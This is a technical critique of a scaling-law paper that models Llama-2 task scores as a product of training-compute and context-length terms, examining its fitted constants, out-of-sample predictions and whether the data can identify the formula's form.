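Montgomery and colleagues name both optimisers and report the bounds. Many scaling-law papers leave out the optimiser or the measure of error it minimised, according to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025). These choices can change the result. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), another survey, summarises work by Li and others in which different optimisers reached notably different solutions from similar starting values, and the starting values sometimes had a dramatic effect.

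For the Llama-2 fit, Montgomery and colleagues do not report the error measure used in the broad search, the random seed, or whether repeated searches agreed. They also do not say whether they weighted the records. By default, curve_fit weights all records equally, so a setting where a model scores zero on everything counts as much as one where it scores 0.5. They give no confidence intervals, although curve_fit returns an estimated covariance matrix from which one can compute standard errors.

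That matrix would probably have been of little use. SciPy's developers warn that redundant constants make it unreliable and can even worsen the fit. In their example, a curve with three constants gives a matrix with a condition number of about 35. Adding a fourth constant that duplicates the first raises the number to about 10^32, and a large condition number suggests that the matrix is unreliable. The product formula has two such redundant pairs, A with C^c and B with n^c. The developers also advise keeping the constants on similar scales, because differences of several orders of magnitude can produce incorrect results. In the arithmetic fit, C^c is about 10^30 and α is about 0.3. A user can correct for this by giving the function the expected scales, but Montgomery and colleagues also don't say whether they did so.

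A poor local stage need not have ruined the fit, since the broad search had already produced a usable answer.

### The fitted values

The table gives the published constants, followed by the compute factors that they imply for the two original models, which cap the predicted scores.

| Task | A | C^c | α | n^c | β | Compute factor, 7B | Compute factor, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9.96 | 9.7 × 10^29 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10^5 | 0.56 | 0.133 | 0.156 |
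| Common sense | 99.39 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 0.40 | 3.5 × 10^3 | 1.12 | 0.534 | 0.632 |
| Translation | 5.55 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 0.23 | 3.0 × 10^2 | 2.97 | 0.138 | 0.159 |

B is about 62 for arithmetic and 96.31 for common sense. Several constants are near the top of their ranges, as one would expect when a change in one constant can be offset by a change in another. C^c can't be read as the amount of compute at which a task becomes easy, and the values of A don't show that common sense responds ten times as strongly to training as arithmetic does.

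For arithmetic, the exponent β is 0.56, and the context factor rises steeply at first and then more and more gradually, so demonstrations keep helping for a while. For translation, β is 2.97, and nearly all of the rise happens within a few hundred tokens, which fits the large jump in scores from the first demonstration.

### A worked prediction for arithmetic

For Llama-2-7B, the ratio C/C^c is 7.77 × 10^22 / (9.7 × 10^29), or 8.0 × 10^−8. Raising this to the power 0.26 gives 0.0143, and multiplying by A gives 0.142. The compute factor is

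f = 1 − exp(−0.142) = 0.133

The same steps give 0.156 for Llama-2-13B. Doubling the training compute therefore raises the predicted score by about 18 percent at any prompt length within the limit.

On the context side, B and n^c combine into a single constant of about 0.085:

g(n) = 1 − exp(−0.085·n^0.56)

At 100 tokens, n^0.56 is 13.2 and g is 0.67. At 1,000 tokens, n^0.56 is 47.9 and g is 0.98. In the formula, nearly all of the gain from context comes within the first 1,000 tokens.

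Multiplying the factors gives a predicted score of 0.089 for Llama-2-7B at 100 tokens and 0.130 at 1,000, a gain of about 0.041. For Llama-2-13B, the score rises from 0.105 to 0.153, a gain of about 0.048. The larger model gains more in absolute terms but the same in percentage terms, because the formula multiplies the compute term by the context term.

Comparing these predictions with the observed scores requires converting demonstrations into tokens. The average arithmetic question has about 78 tokens and the average demonstration about 76, weighted by the number of questions from each dataset. The next table uses these lengths. Its observed scores are averages over the six checkpoints of each size, and the formula's predictions for those six are almost identical.

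| Demonstrations | Approximate tokens | 7B predicted | 7B observed | 13B predicted | 13B observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 154 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 305 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 608 | 0.127 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| 15 | 1,214 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| 31 | 2,426 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.155 |

This is a good match for a formula with effectively four adjustable constants, but the predictions are too high for short prompts, especially those with no demonstrations, and too low for long ones. The 64k version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.150 with 255 demonstrations, and the 128k version of Llama-2-13B scored 0.174 with 63, each above the maximum the fitted formula allows for that model. Scores seem to rise more slowly than the curve and keep rising after it levels off.

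Some of the mismatch may be due to the arithmetic here. The prompt lengths are approximate, and the compute factor is sensitive to rounding in α because C/C^c is so small. If the true α is 0.255 or 0.265 instead of 0.260, the factor for Llama-2-7B changes to about 0.143 or 0.123. But an error in α would shift all the predictions for one model in the same direction, so it could not explain why they are too high at one end and too low at the other.

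### How close the fit comes

The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the residuals regardless of sign, was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. Montgomery and colleagues computed these errors on the same records they used for fitting, so the errors measure how well the formula can describe those records and give little evidence of how well it would predict the scores of new models. Where the prompt fits, arithmetic scores mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.17, so an error of 0.010 is roughly 8 percent of a typical score. The relative error is about the same for common sense, where scores are mostly between 0.45 and 0.65, although Montgomery and colleagues call the arithmetic fit excellent.

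Much of the common-sense error comes from the eight boundary records, where the observed scores lie between 0.26 and 0.34. The formula misses by that full amount if it predicts zero, and by 0.23 to 0.32 if it predicts a normal score. Either way, these eight records contribute about 0.02 to the overall average error of 0.037, so the formula describes common sense better at ordinary prompt lengths than that average suggests. Grouping the results by dataset before averaging would have removed much of the problem. The problem is smaller for translation, because the demonstrations in four of the five languages are long enough to cross the limit at the same setting, and most of the scores fall almost to zero there.

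On the other hand, the average includes some very easy records. In 12 records for each task, the prompt is far too long for the checkpoint and the score is at or near zero. Any formula with a cutoff gets these right. Leaving them out would raise the average error for common sense from 0.037 to about 0.041.

Another source of error is the extension training, which appears in the formula only as a tiny increase in compute but sometimes changed the scores considerably. Without demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 0.089 on arithmetic in its 4k version and 0.049 in its 128k version, while Llama-2-13B's translation score rose from 0.023 to 0.101. With demonstrations, the changes were smaller. The six checkpoints of each size are useful for testing long prompts, but they aren't six independent models, and the differences between them show that compute does not determine a model's score even within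 one family.

### Removing the limit penalty

Montgomery and colleagues also tested how much the third factor contributes. They fitted the arithmetic records twice, once with the limit penalty and once without it.

| Mean absolute error | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within the limit | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Prompts beyond the limit | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| All records | 0.010 | 0.029 |

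Without the penalty, the formula can only rise with prompt length, while the observed scores rise and then collapse. The fitted curve therefore predicts scores that are much too high beyond the limit. The near-zero scores there also pull the whole curve down, so its predictions are too low for prompts within the limit. As a result, the error on those prompts nearly doubles, even though the penalty has almost no effect on them.

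These averages also imply that most of the eight boundary records counted as within the limit. An overall error of 0.029 without the penalty means that about 14 of the 120 arithmetic records lie beyond the limit, whereas the approximate prompt lengths would put 20 there, including all eight boundary records. If the formula predicted zero for all 20, its average error on them would be 0.034, not 0.014. The real prompts were therefore probably a little shorter than the published token lengths suggest.

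The comparison confirms that a formula covering prompts of any length needs a cutoff. It is weak evidence for the rest of the formula, because a sum of compute and context terms would benefit from the cutoff in the same way. Someone whose prompts never exceed a model's context limit could drop the penalty and the records beyond the limit, and would probably get much the same curve.

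## Predictions for other models and longer prompts

Montgomery and colleagues also tested the formula on scores they had not used to fit it. These came from five other models, prompts above 10,000 tokens, and a version of Llama-2-7B whose context window another developer had extended by a different method.

### Five other models

The five models were Qwen2.5-0.5B from Alibaba, three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, and Llama-2-70B. Montgomery and colleagues kept the constants from the Llama-2 fit, tested each model at its context limit and recorded the residuals. Gemma-2 has a limit of 8k tokens, but in every second layer a token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Their software did not support this windowed attention, so they treated Gemma-2's limit as 4k.

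| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4k | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10^22 | 32k | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10^23 | 4k | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10^23 | 4k | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4k | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |
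| Mean absolute residual | | | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.042 |

Compared with those in the fit, the mean errors are about four times as large for arithmetic, more than twice as large for common sense and six times as large for translation. Montgomery and colleagues describe this as good generalization, with many errors near or below 5 points. Six of the 15 residuals are below 0.05 and another five are below 0.06.

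But five points is a lot on a task where scores are below 0.2. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fit predicts a translation score of 0.118, so a residual of −0.057 means the model scored about half the predicted value. The next table gives each model's predicted score, calculated from the published constants, and the score that the residual implies.

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
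| Gemma-2-2B | 0.100 → 0.166 | 0.380 → 0.640 | 0.107 → 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.111 → 0.168 | 0.437 → 0.445 | 0.118 → 0.061 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.196 → 0.265 | 0.770 → 0.821 | 0.194 → 0.211 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.231 → 0.229 | 0.859 → 0.828 | 0.225 → 0.200 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.282 → 0.306 | 0.939 → 0.840 | 0.269 → 0.215 |

These figures are approximate because they use a limit penalty of 1, although the models were at their context limits and a prompt of exactly that length would get a penalty of 0.5. Halving the predictions would put Llama-2-70B at about 0.40 on common sense, far below what Llama-2-13B scored with a few demonstrations, so a penalty near 1 seems more likely.

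The formula is most accurate on Llama-2-70B, which comes from the same family as the fitted models and used about five times as much training compute as Llama-2-13B. Its error is 1 percent of the predicted score on arithmetic, 4 percent on common sense and 11 percent on translation. This is the paper's most encouraging result, though it covers only one model.

Across families, compute is a poorer guide. Qwen2.5-0.5B took more training compute than Gemma-2-2B but scored much lower on common sense and translation. No formula in which the score rises with C can get both models right, whatever its constants. On common sense the gap is about 0.195 in the wrong direction, so any such formula must miss at least one of the two by nearly 0.10. (The context factor has levelled off for both, so the difference in prompt length does not help.)

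The way the developers split compute between model size and training tokens may explain part of this. Based on C and the sizes in the models' names, I estimate that Qwen2.5-0.5B had at least 25,000 training tokens per parameter and Gemma-2-2B about 1,000. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.23 for Qwen and 2.12 for Gemma. It therefore ranks them correctly despite the difference in compute, which a formula based on C alone cannot do.

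Montgomery and colleagues note that their fit tends to underestimate models with little compute and slightly overestimate those with a lot. For example, it predicts that the common-sense score rises 2.5-fold from the smallest to the largest of the three Gemma models, whereas the implied scores rise 1.3-fold. The figures for translation are the same, and for arithmetic they are 2.8 and 1.8. Gemma-2-27B used five times the compute of Gemma-2-9B but scored only about 0.02 higher on common sense and almost no higher on translation. The fit's estimate of the effect of compute came from just two model sizes and is too steep for Gemma.

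One way to judge how much the compute factor helps is to compare the formula with a rule that ignores compute and gives every model the plateau score that the fit assigns to Llama-2-13B. That rule has a mean error of about 0.071 on arithmetic, 0.158 on common sense and 0.051 on translation. The formula is clearly better on the first two tasks, but on translation its error of 0.042 is only a little lower.

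### The range of training compute

In the table, training compute for these tests ranges from 2.4 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^24, a factor of about 83, or just under two orders of magnitude. Montgomery and colleagues say the tests span three orders of magnitude, perhaps because they counted the exponents 22, 23 and 24.

The tests cover an even smaller range of training compute beyond the fitted models, about one order of magnitude upwards and half of one downwards. Gemma-2-27B was trained with 13 times the compute of Llama-2-13B, and Gemma-2-2B with about a third of the compute of Llama-2-7B.

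### Prompts above 10,000 tokens

To test the formula on longer prompts, Montgomery and colleagues refitted it without the records whose prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens, then predicted their scores. The mean absolute error was 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common sense and 0.006 for translation. They conclude that the formula extrapolates reliably to longer contexts.

The context factor levels off well before 10,000 tokens on all three tasks, so beyond that length the formula predicts a flat line up to the context limit and zero after it. Many other curves would predict the same, including ones with quite different shapes at short lengths, where most of the gain from demonstrations occurs.

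The error also averages over very different records. Judging by the average demonstration length, the held-out prompts are those with 255 and 511 demonstrations, which gives 24 records per task. The prompt fits in ten of these, and in another ten it is far too long for the checkpoint, so predicting zero is easy. The remaining four are boundary records, where some datasets' prompts fit and others do not. On the common sense task, these four account for about 0.05 of the 0.067 error.

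For the ten records that fit, a simple alternative to the formula is to assume that each checkpoint keeps the score it had with 127 demonstrations. Montgomery and colleagues do not publish the constants of the second fit, so the table compares this rule with the original fit.

| Task | Error of the original fit | Error of repeating the score at 127 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.013 |
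| Common sense | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Translation | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The rule does about as well as the original fit, and better on common sense, even though that fit included these ten records. Unlike the formula, the rule needs a score for each checkpoint at a shorter length. That matters for predicting differences between models, but the test was about longer prompts.

Some scores also fall before the prompt reaches the limit. The 64k version of Llama-2-13B scored 0.169 on arithmetic with 63 demonstrations, 0.159 with 255 and 0.136 with 511. The formula cannot produce such a gradual fall.

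The paper also overstates its range of context lengths when it claims to cover four orders of magnitude. The average arithmetic prompt grows from about 78 tokens without demonstrations to about 39,000 with 511 demonstrations, which is a factor of 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

### Another extension method

To see whether their choice of YaRN matters, Montgomery and colleagues also tested a 32k version of Llama-2-7B that Together made with position interpolation. It has almost the same training compute as the YaRN version, so the formula predicts nearly the same scores for both.

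| Residual | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation (Together) | +0.014 | +0.079 | −0.005 |
| YaRN | +0.005 | +0.014 | −0.005 |

They conclude that the choice of method has little impact. That is fair for arithmetic and translation, but on common sense Together's version scored 0.065 higher, which is more than the fit's average error on that task. The method may not be the reason, because Together trained on 1.5 billion tokens of varied text, whereas the YaRN version was trained on 0.84 billion tokens of books.

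It is unclear which prompts were used to calculate these residuals. A residual of +0.014 implies a score of about 0.55 for the YaRN version on common sense, but its published scores are 0.457 with 255 demonstrations and 0.276 with 511. Montgomery and colleagues may have filled the context separately for each dataset, or averaged over several prompt lengths. If they averaged, errors in opposite directions could cancel, both here and in the test on the five models, and the implied scores given earlier would be less accurate.

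### Lower scores after an extension

According to the formula, extending a model's context limit should barely affect its score on prompts that already fit, because the extra training hardly raises C. But the observed scores often went down. The table compares the original 4k versions with the 128k versions on prompts that fit easily into both.

| Task and model | No demonstrations | 1 | 7 | 15 |
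|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 7B | 0.089 → 0.049 | 0.099 → 0.091 | 0.120 → 0.113 | 0.136 → 0.129 |
| Arithmetic, 13B | 0.088 → 0.069 | 0.115 → 0.108 | 0.137 → 0.138 | 0.148 → 0.157 |
| Common sense, 7B | 0.376 → 0.338 | 0.489 → 0.450 | 0.536 → 0.490 | 0.536 → 0.504 |
| Common sense, 13B | 0.453 → 0.480 | 0.604 → 0.578 | 0.660 → 0.632 | 0.659 → 0.628 |
| Translation, 7B | 0.031 → 0.040 | 0.147 → 0.125 | 0.154 → 0.140 | 0.156 → 0.144 |
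| Translation, 13B | 0.023 → 0.101 | 0.166 → 0.145 | 0.180 → 0.162 | 0.181 → 0.163 |

The score fell in 19 of the 24 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on arithmetic without demonstrations, it fell with each of the five doublings of the context limit, from 0.089 to 0.076, 0.072, 0.069, 0.057 and 0.049. Montgomery and colleagues point out the pattern for common sense and translation and call the score "inversely proportional" to the context limit. Strict inverse proportionality would halve the score with each doubling, which is a far larger drop than the table shows.

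They suspect that translation got worse because of the training text, not the longer limit. The extension used PG-19, whose books are mostly in English. This is plausible, but it does not explain all the results. Llama-2-13B's translation score without demonstrations rose more than fourfold after the same kind of training. Together's more varied text also brought no advantage in translation, although that mix may have been mostly English too.

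Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) offer a different explanation in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They argue that when a model can find useful information in the preceding text, there is less need to store that information in its parameters during training. Longer training sequences would then make the model more dependent on context and worse at answering questions without it.

To test this, they trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They varied the length of the training sequences from 512 to 32,768 tokens and kept the books and the number of tokens and training steps the same. At all four model sizes, scores on multiple-choice questions without demonstrations rose as the training sequences lengthened to about 2,048 tokens, then declined. The questions included CommonsenseQA, PIQA and ARC, which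 are also among Montgomery and colleagues' common-sense datasets. In a control with equally long sequences but no useful long-range context, both the rise and the decline disappeared.

The text was the same at every length, so a poor choice of text cannot explain that decline. It is less certain that the same thing happened to Llama 2, because it had already learned from 2 trillion tokens and the extension took only 400 steps. Uzunoglu and colleagues' account predicts the largest losses on prompts without demonstrations. Llama-2-7B's arithmetic scores fit this well, falling 45 percent without demonstrations and 5 percent with fifteen. Llama-2-13B's common-sense and translation scores do the opposite, rising without demonstrations and falling with them.

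The Llama-2 checkpoints cannot show whether the effect comes from the higher context limit or from the extra training on books, because a higher limit always came with more of that training, from 0.2 billion tokens for the 8k versions to 3.4 billion for the 128k versions. Either way, the formula has no term for the effect. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes a scaling law for long-context performance with separate terms for the amounts of short-context and long-context training.

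### Extrapolating to much larger models

Montgomery and colleagues fitted their curves to a narrow range of training compute and warn that the curves may fail for models far beyond it. The formula's predictions for such models are still worth examining, since people mostly want scaling laws for models larger than the ones they have.

At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 130 times the compute of Llama-2-13B, the arithmetic fit predicts a score of 0.45 with a long prompt. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were trained with roughly this much compute. With a 100-token prompt, the context factor is 0.67, so the prediction drops to about 0.30, and more training compute could not raise it above 0.67.

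*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, gives enough detail to compare a prediction with real scores. Its larger model, V4-Pro, is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (the active parameters). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The active parameters give a C of 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The arithmetic fit predicts a score of 0.39, give or take 0.02 because α is rounded.

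V4-Pro scored 0.926 on GSM8K with eight demonstrations and 0.645 on MATH with four. Both scores are from the base model, so post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length) does not explain the gap between them and the predicted 0.39. The mix of tasks is a bigger obstacle to the comparison, since GSM8K and MATH together supply only 14 percent of Montgomery and colleagues' arithmetic questions. If the prediction is right, V4-Pro would average about 0.33 on the other 86 percent, which are mostly short problems from DeepMind Mathematics. A model that solves 93 percent of GSM8K would probably do much better than that. Under the formula, an average of 0.9 would take about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 300 times V4-Pro's compute.

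The common-sense fit seems to set too low a limit on scores for short prompts. An average question in that set has about 74 tokens, which gives a context factor of 0.72, so the fit predicts that no model can average more than 0.72 without demonstrations. V4-Pro scored 0.880 on HellaSwag and 0.815 on WinoGrande without any. These are only two of the eight datasets, and DeepSeek's test set-up may differ, but strong models evidently need demonstrations less than the formula implies.

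The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, was trained with about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. The formula predicts that V4-Pro will score a third higher than V4-Flash on arithmetic. V4-Pro scored 2 percent higher on GSM8K, where V4-Flash already scored 0.908, and 12 percent higher on MATH.

A later model shows how much scores can change without more compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 0.930 on GSM8K and 0.611 on MATH for a base model that it lists as having 8 or 16 billion active parameters. Even with 16 billion, the model would have needed about 100 trillion training tokens to match V4-Pro's compute. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data.

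Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out training data, architecture and post-training. They expect these factors to change the formula's constants but not necessarily its form. If so, each new family of models needs its own fit, and a developer who changes the data between a small model and a large one cannot rely on constants fitted to the small one.

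## What the published scores can and cannot identify

A formula can fit a set of scores well even if the scores don't determine some of its constants, or even its form. Montgomery and colleagues published their fitted constants and each checkpoint's average score at every number of demonstrations, which is enough to check how much of the formula the scores determine. The results here are calculated from those rounded figures without refitting the formula.

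### Redundant constants

A constant is identifiable if the data can determine its value. The constants A and C^c are not identifiable, because only their combination a = A/(C^c)^α affects the predictions. In the arithmetic fit, for example, an A of 0.277 with a C^c of 10^24 gives the same a (about 1.6 × 10^−7) as the published values. B and n^c combine into b in the same way, so the scores can determine at most four constants (a, α, b and β), however many scores there are.

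Equivalent pairs of constants fit the scores equally well, so the search bounds seem to have determined which pair was published. For arithmetic, C^c is at 97 percent of its upper bound of 10^30, and n^c, at 1.3 × 10^5, is practically equal to its bound of 131,072. For common sense, C^c is much lower, at 1.5 × 10^28, but A is 99.39, close to its upper bound of 100. Any C^c above about 1.52 × 10^28 would have needed an A above 100 to give the same curve. The bound on B limits n^c for common sense in the same way, to about 3,600 tokens, and the published value is 3,500. Only the translation constants are some distance from these limits. With other bounds, the search could have returned quite different constants that give the same predictions.

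Like C^c, n^c therefore does not measure what a task requires. It is hundreds of times larger for arithmetic than for translation, but the fitted context factor reaches one half at about 42 tokens for arithmetic and 83 for translation. At a context length of n^c, the factor is 1 − exp(−B), which is practically 1 on all three tasks.

A four-constant version is easier to interpret. It fixes a reference compute C₀ and a reference length n₀ in advance:

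P = [1 − (1 − p)^((C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − (1 − q)^((n/n₀)^β)]

Here p is the compute factor at C₀ and q is the context factor at n₀. For prompts within the limit, this formula is equivalent to the previous one, because exp(−a·C^α) equals exp(−a·C₀^α) raised to the power (C/C₀)^α. The table shows the published constants converted to this form, with Llama-2-7B's training compute as C₀ and 100 tokens as n₀.

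| Task | p | α | q | β | Compute for a factor of 0.5 (FLOP) | Tokens for a factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.133 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 42 |
| Common sense | 0.534 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 43 |
| Translation | 0.138 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 2.97 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 83 |

The halfway points describe the curves, but some are far outside the range of the data. For arithmetic and translation, the halfway compute is more than 200 times the training compute of Llama-2-13B.

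### Two levels of training compute

α is also poorly determined, but for a different reason, and rewriting the formula doesn't help. C takes practically only two values, so the scores can fix at most two plateau heights (the predicted scores with a long prompt). With its two constants, the compute factor can pass exactly through any two heights between 0 and 1.

For arithmetic, the fitted heights are 0.133 for Llama-2-7B and 0.156 for Llama-2-13B. Setting 1 − exp(−a·C^α) equal to each height gives a·C^α = 0.1427 and 0.1696. The second value is 1.188 times the first, while the compute is 1.959 times as large, so

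α = ln(1.188)/ln(1.959) = 0.26

This recovers the published exponent from a difference of only 0.023 between two scores. The next table shows what happens if the larger model's plateau is 0.010 higher or lower.

| Plateau of Llama-2-13B | α | Predicted score at 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Compute for a score of 0.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| 0.156 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
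| 0.166 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 6.5 × 10^24 |

(The 3.7 in the middle row differs from the 3.4 in the previous table only because of rounding.)

An error of 0.010 is realistic because it is the fit's average error on arithmetic. With 3,550 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score of 0.15 a standard error of about 0.006. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of that sampling error. Averaging over more prompt lengths or checkpoints reduces it less than averaging independent scores would, because those records reuse the same questions.

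The published scores show the same instability. With 15 demonstrations, the average arithmetic scores are 0.131 for the smaller model and 0.152 for the larger. Treating these as the plateaus gives an α of 0.24. With 63 demonstrations, the versions with context limits of 16k or more average 0.139 and 0.172, which gives an α of 0.34. These two values of α lead to predicted scores of 0.26 and 0.36, respectively, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

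On common-sense tasks, the averages with seven demonstrations are 0.515 and 0.646. They imply an α of 0.54, well above the published 0.40. The boundary records may have pulled the fit away from the plateaus.

Two plateau heights also don't determine the shape of the curve. Each curve in the following table has two constants and passes exactly through the arithmetic plateaus of 0.133 and 0.156. The first column of predictions uses the training compute of Gemma-2-27B, and the second uses that of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

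| Curve for the compute term | Score at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Score at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−a·C^α), as published | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Power law without a ceiling | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Log-odds linear in log C | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Score linear in log C | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Shortfall from 1 as a power law | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The Llama-2 fit gives no reason to prefer any of these curves. Choosing between them requires scores from other models, which also differ in training data and architecture.

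Lourie and colleagues explain why extrapolation from so few levels is fragile. When a scaling law behaves like a straight line on logarithmic axes, errors at the ends of the fitted range do the most damage because they tilt the line, while an error in the middle only shifts it. With only two levels, an error at either one tilts the line. After the conversion that makes the compute factor a straight line, an error in Llama-2-13B's height is multiplied by 4.8 in a prediction for 2 × 10^24 FLOP. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) similarly notes that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the fitted range.

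A wider range of models would help but would not guarantee a precise forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to four existing sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When the fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75, so a small fitting error is not enough reason to trust a single extrapolated curve.

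*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines a very similar problem in loss prediction. Many researchers train all their models with the same number of tokens per parameter. The loss terms for model size and data then shrink together, and if their exponents are similar, the runs determine little more than their sum. In experiments with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to designs that varied the ratio more freely predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. The paper also derives a test of whether the ratios vary enough, using only the planned ratios and a rough estimate of one exponent. Thirteen of 24 published designs failed the test.

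A better choice of models removes this kind of problem, but not the redundancy of A and C^c. Two levels of compute cannot check a two-constant curve, and a researcher can see this before running any tests.

### Ratios and differences

The same scores provide evidence on whether the compute and context terms multiply or add. If they multiply, the ratio of Llama-2-13B's score to Llama-2-7B's stays constant as the prompt grows, whereas if they add, the difference between the scores stays constant. This test does not depend on the shape of either term, so the problems with α do not affect it.

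The table compares prompts with no demonstrations and with three, for the original 4k versions and the 128k versions. The last three columns give each rule's predicted score for Llama-2-13B with three demonstrations, based on the other three scores, and the model's actual score.

| Task and version | Ratio, 0 → 3 | Difference, 0 → 3 | Product predicts | Sum predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
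| Common sense, 4k | 1.20 → 1.25 | 0.077 → 0.131 | 0.624 | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Common sense, 128k | 1.42 → 1.28 | 0.142 → 0.140 | 0.704 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| Arithmetic, 4k | 0.99 → 1.14 | −0.001 → 0.016 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| Arithmetic, 128k | 1.41 → 1.16 | 0.020 → 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| Translation, 4k | 0.74 → 1.13 | −0.008 → 0.020 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.175 |
| Translation, 128k | 2.53 → 1.11 | 0.061 → 0.015 | 0.354 | 0.201 | 0.155 |

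On common sense, the 4k scores fit a product better, since the ratio barely changes while the difference grows by 70 percent. The 128k scores fit a sum better, since the difference is almost constant while the ratio falls. Averaging all six versions of each model does not settle which form is better, because the product then predicts 0.677 and the sum 0.623, and the observed score of 0.648 is about halfway between them.

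The arithmetic results are similar for the 128k versions, where the sum's prediction is close and the product's is 0.026 too high. The 4k versions can't distinguish the rules. The two models score almost the same without demonstrations, so both rules wrongly predict that they will score almost the same with three demonstrations. Averaged over all versions, the observed arithmetic score is 0.129, which is closer to the product's prediction of 0.125 than to the sum's 0.119.

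Neither a positive constant ratio nor a fixed difference can describe the translation scores, because in the 4k versions the larger model starts out worse than the smaller one and ends up better. In the 128k versions, it starts with two and a half times the smaller model's score and ends only 11 percent ahead. The product's prediction of 0.354 is more than double the observed score.

On all three tasks, the larger model gains more from three demonstrations than either rule predicts in the 4k versions, and less than the product predicts in the 128k versions. The versions differ by a small amount of extra training on books, which gives little reason to expect compute and context to combine differently. More likely, the scores without demonstrations are unreliable measures of ability. Common-sense answers were limited to five tokens, so a model that could pick the right option might still fail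 by starting a sentence instead of naming the option. The extra training may have changed how often the models did this.

It would be natural to leave out those scores and start from one demonstration, but this removes most of the information. If a smaller model scores s₀ with the short prompt and s₁ with the long one, and a larger model scores S₀ with the short prompt, the two predictions for the larger model with the long prompt differ by

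(S₀ − s₀) × (s₁ − s₀)/s₀

The product and the sum predict scores for the larger model that differ by its initial lead multiplied by the smaller model's percentage gain. If either the lead or the gain is small, the two predictions are nearly the same. On common-sense tasks, Llama-2-7B's average score rises by 46 percent from zero to three demonstrations, so the predictions differ by 0.054. From three to 31 demonstrations, it rises by less than 1 percent, and the predictions differ by less than 0.001.

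Starting from one demonstration gives small gaps and inconsistent results, as the averages over all six versions show.

| Task | Demonstrations | Product predicts | Sum predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1 → 3 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.648 |
| Common sense | 1 → 15 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Arithmetic | 1 → 15 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.152 |
| Translation | 1 → 15 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.172 |

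Common-sense scores are closer to the product's predictions with three demonstrations and to the sum's with 15, but the standard error of a single score on that task is about 0.012, roughly the size of the gap between the two. Arithmetic scores agree well with the product on average, but the observed score is below both predictions in the 4k and 8k versions and above both in the other four.

The published scores are compatible with a product but give little reason to choose it over a sum. Montgomery and colleagues did not report fitting a sum or any other way of combining the terms. They compared their curve only with approaches that ignore context and with a version that lacks the limit penalty, and neither comparison tests how the terms combine.

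### An experiment that could settle the question

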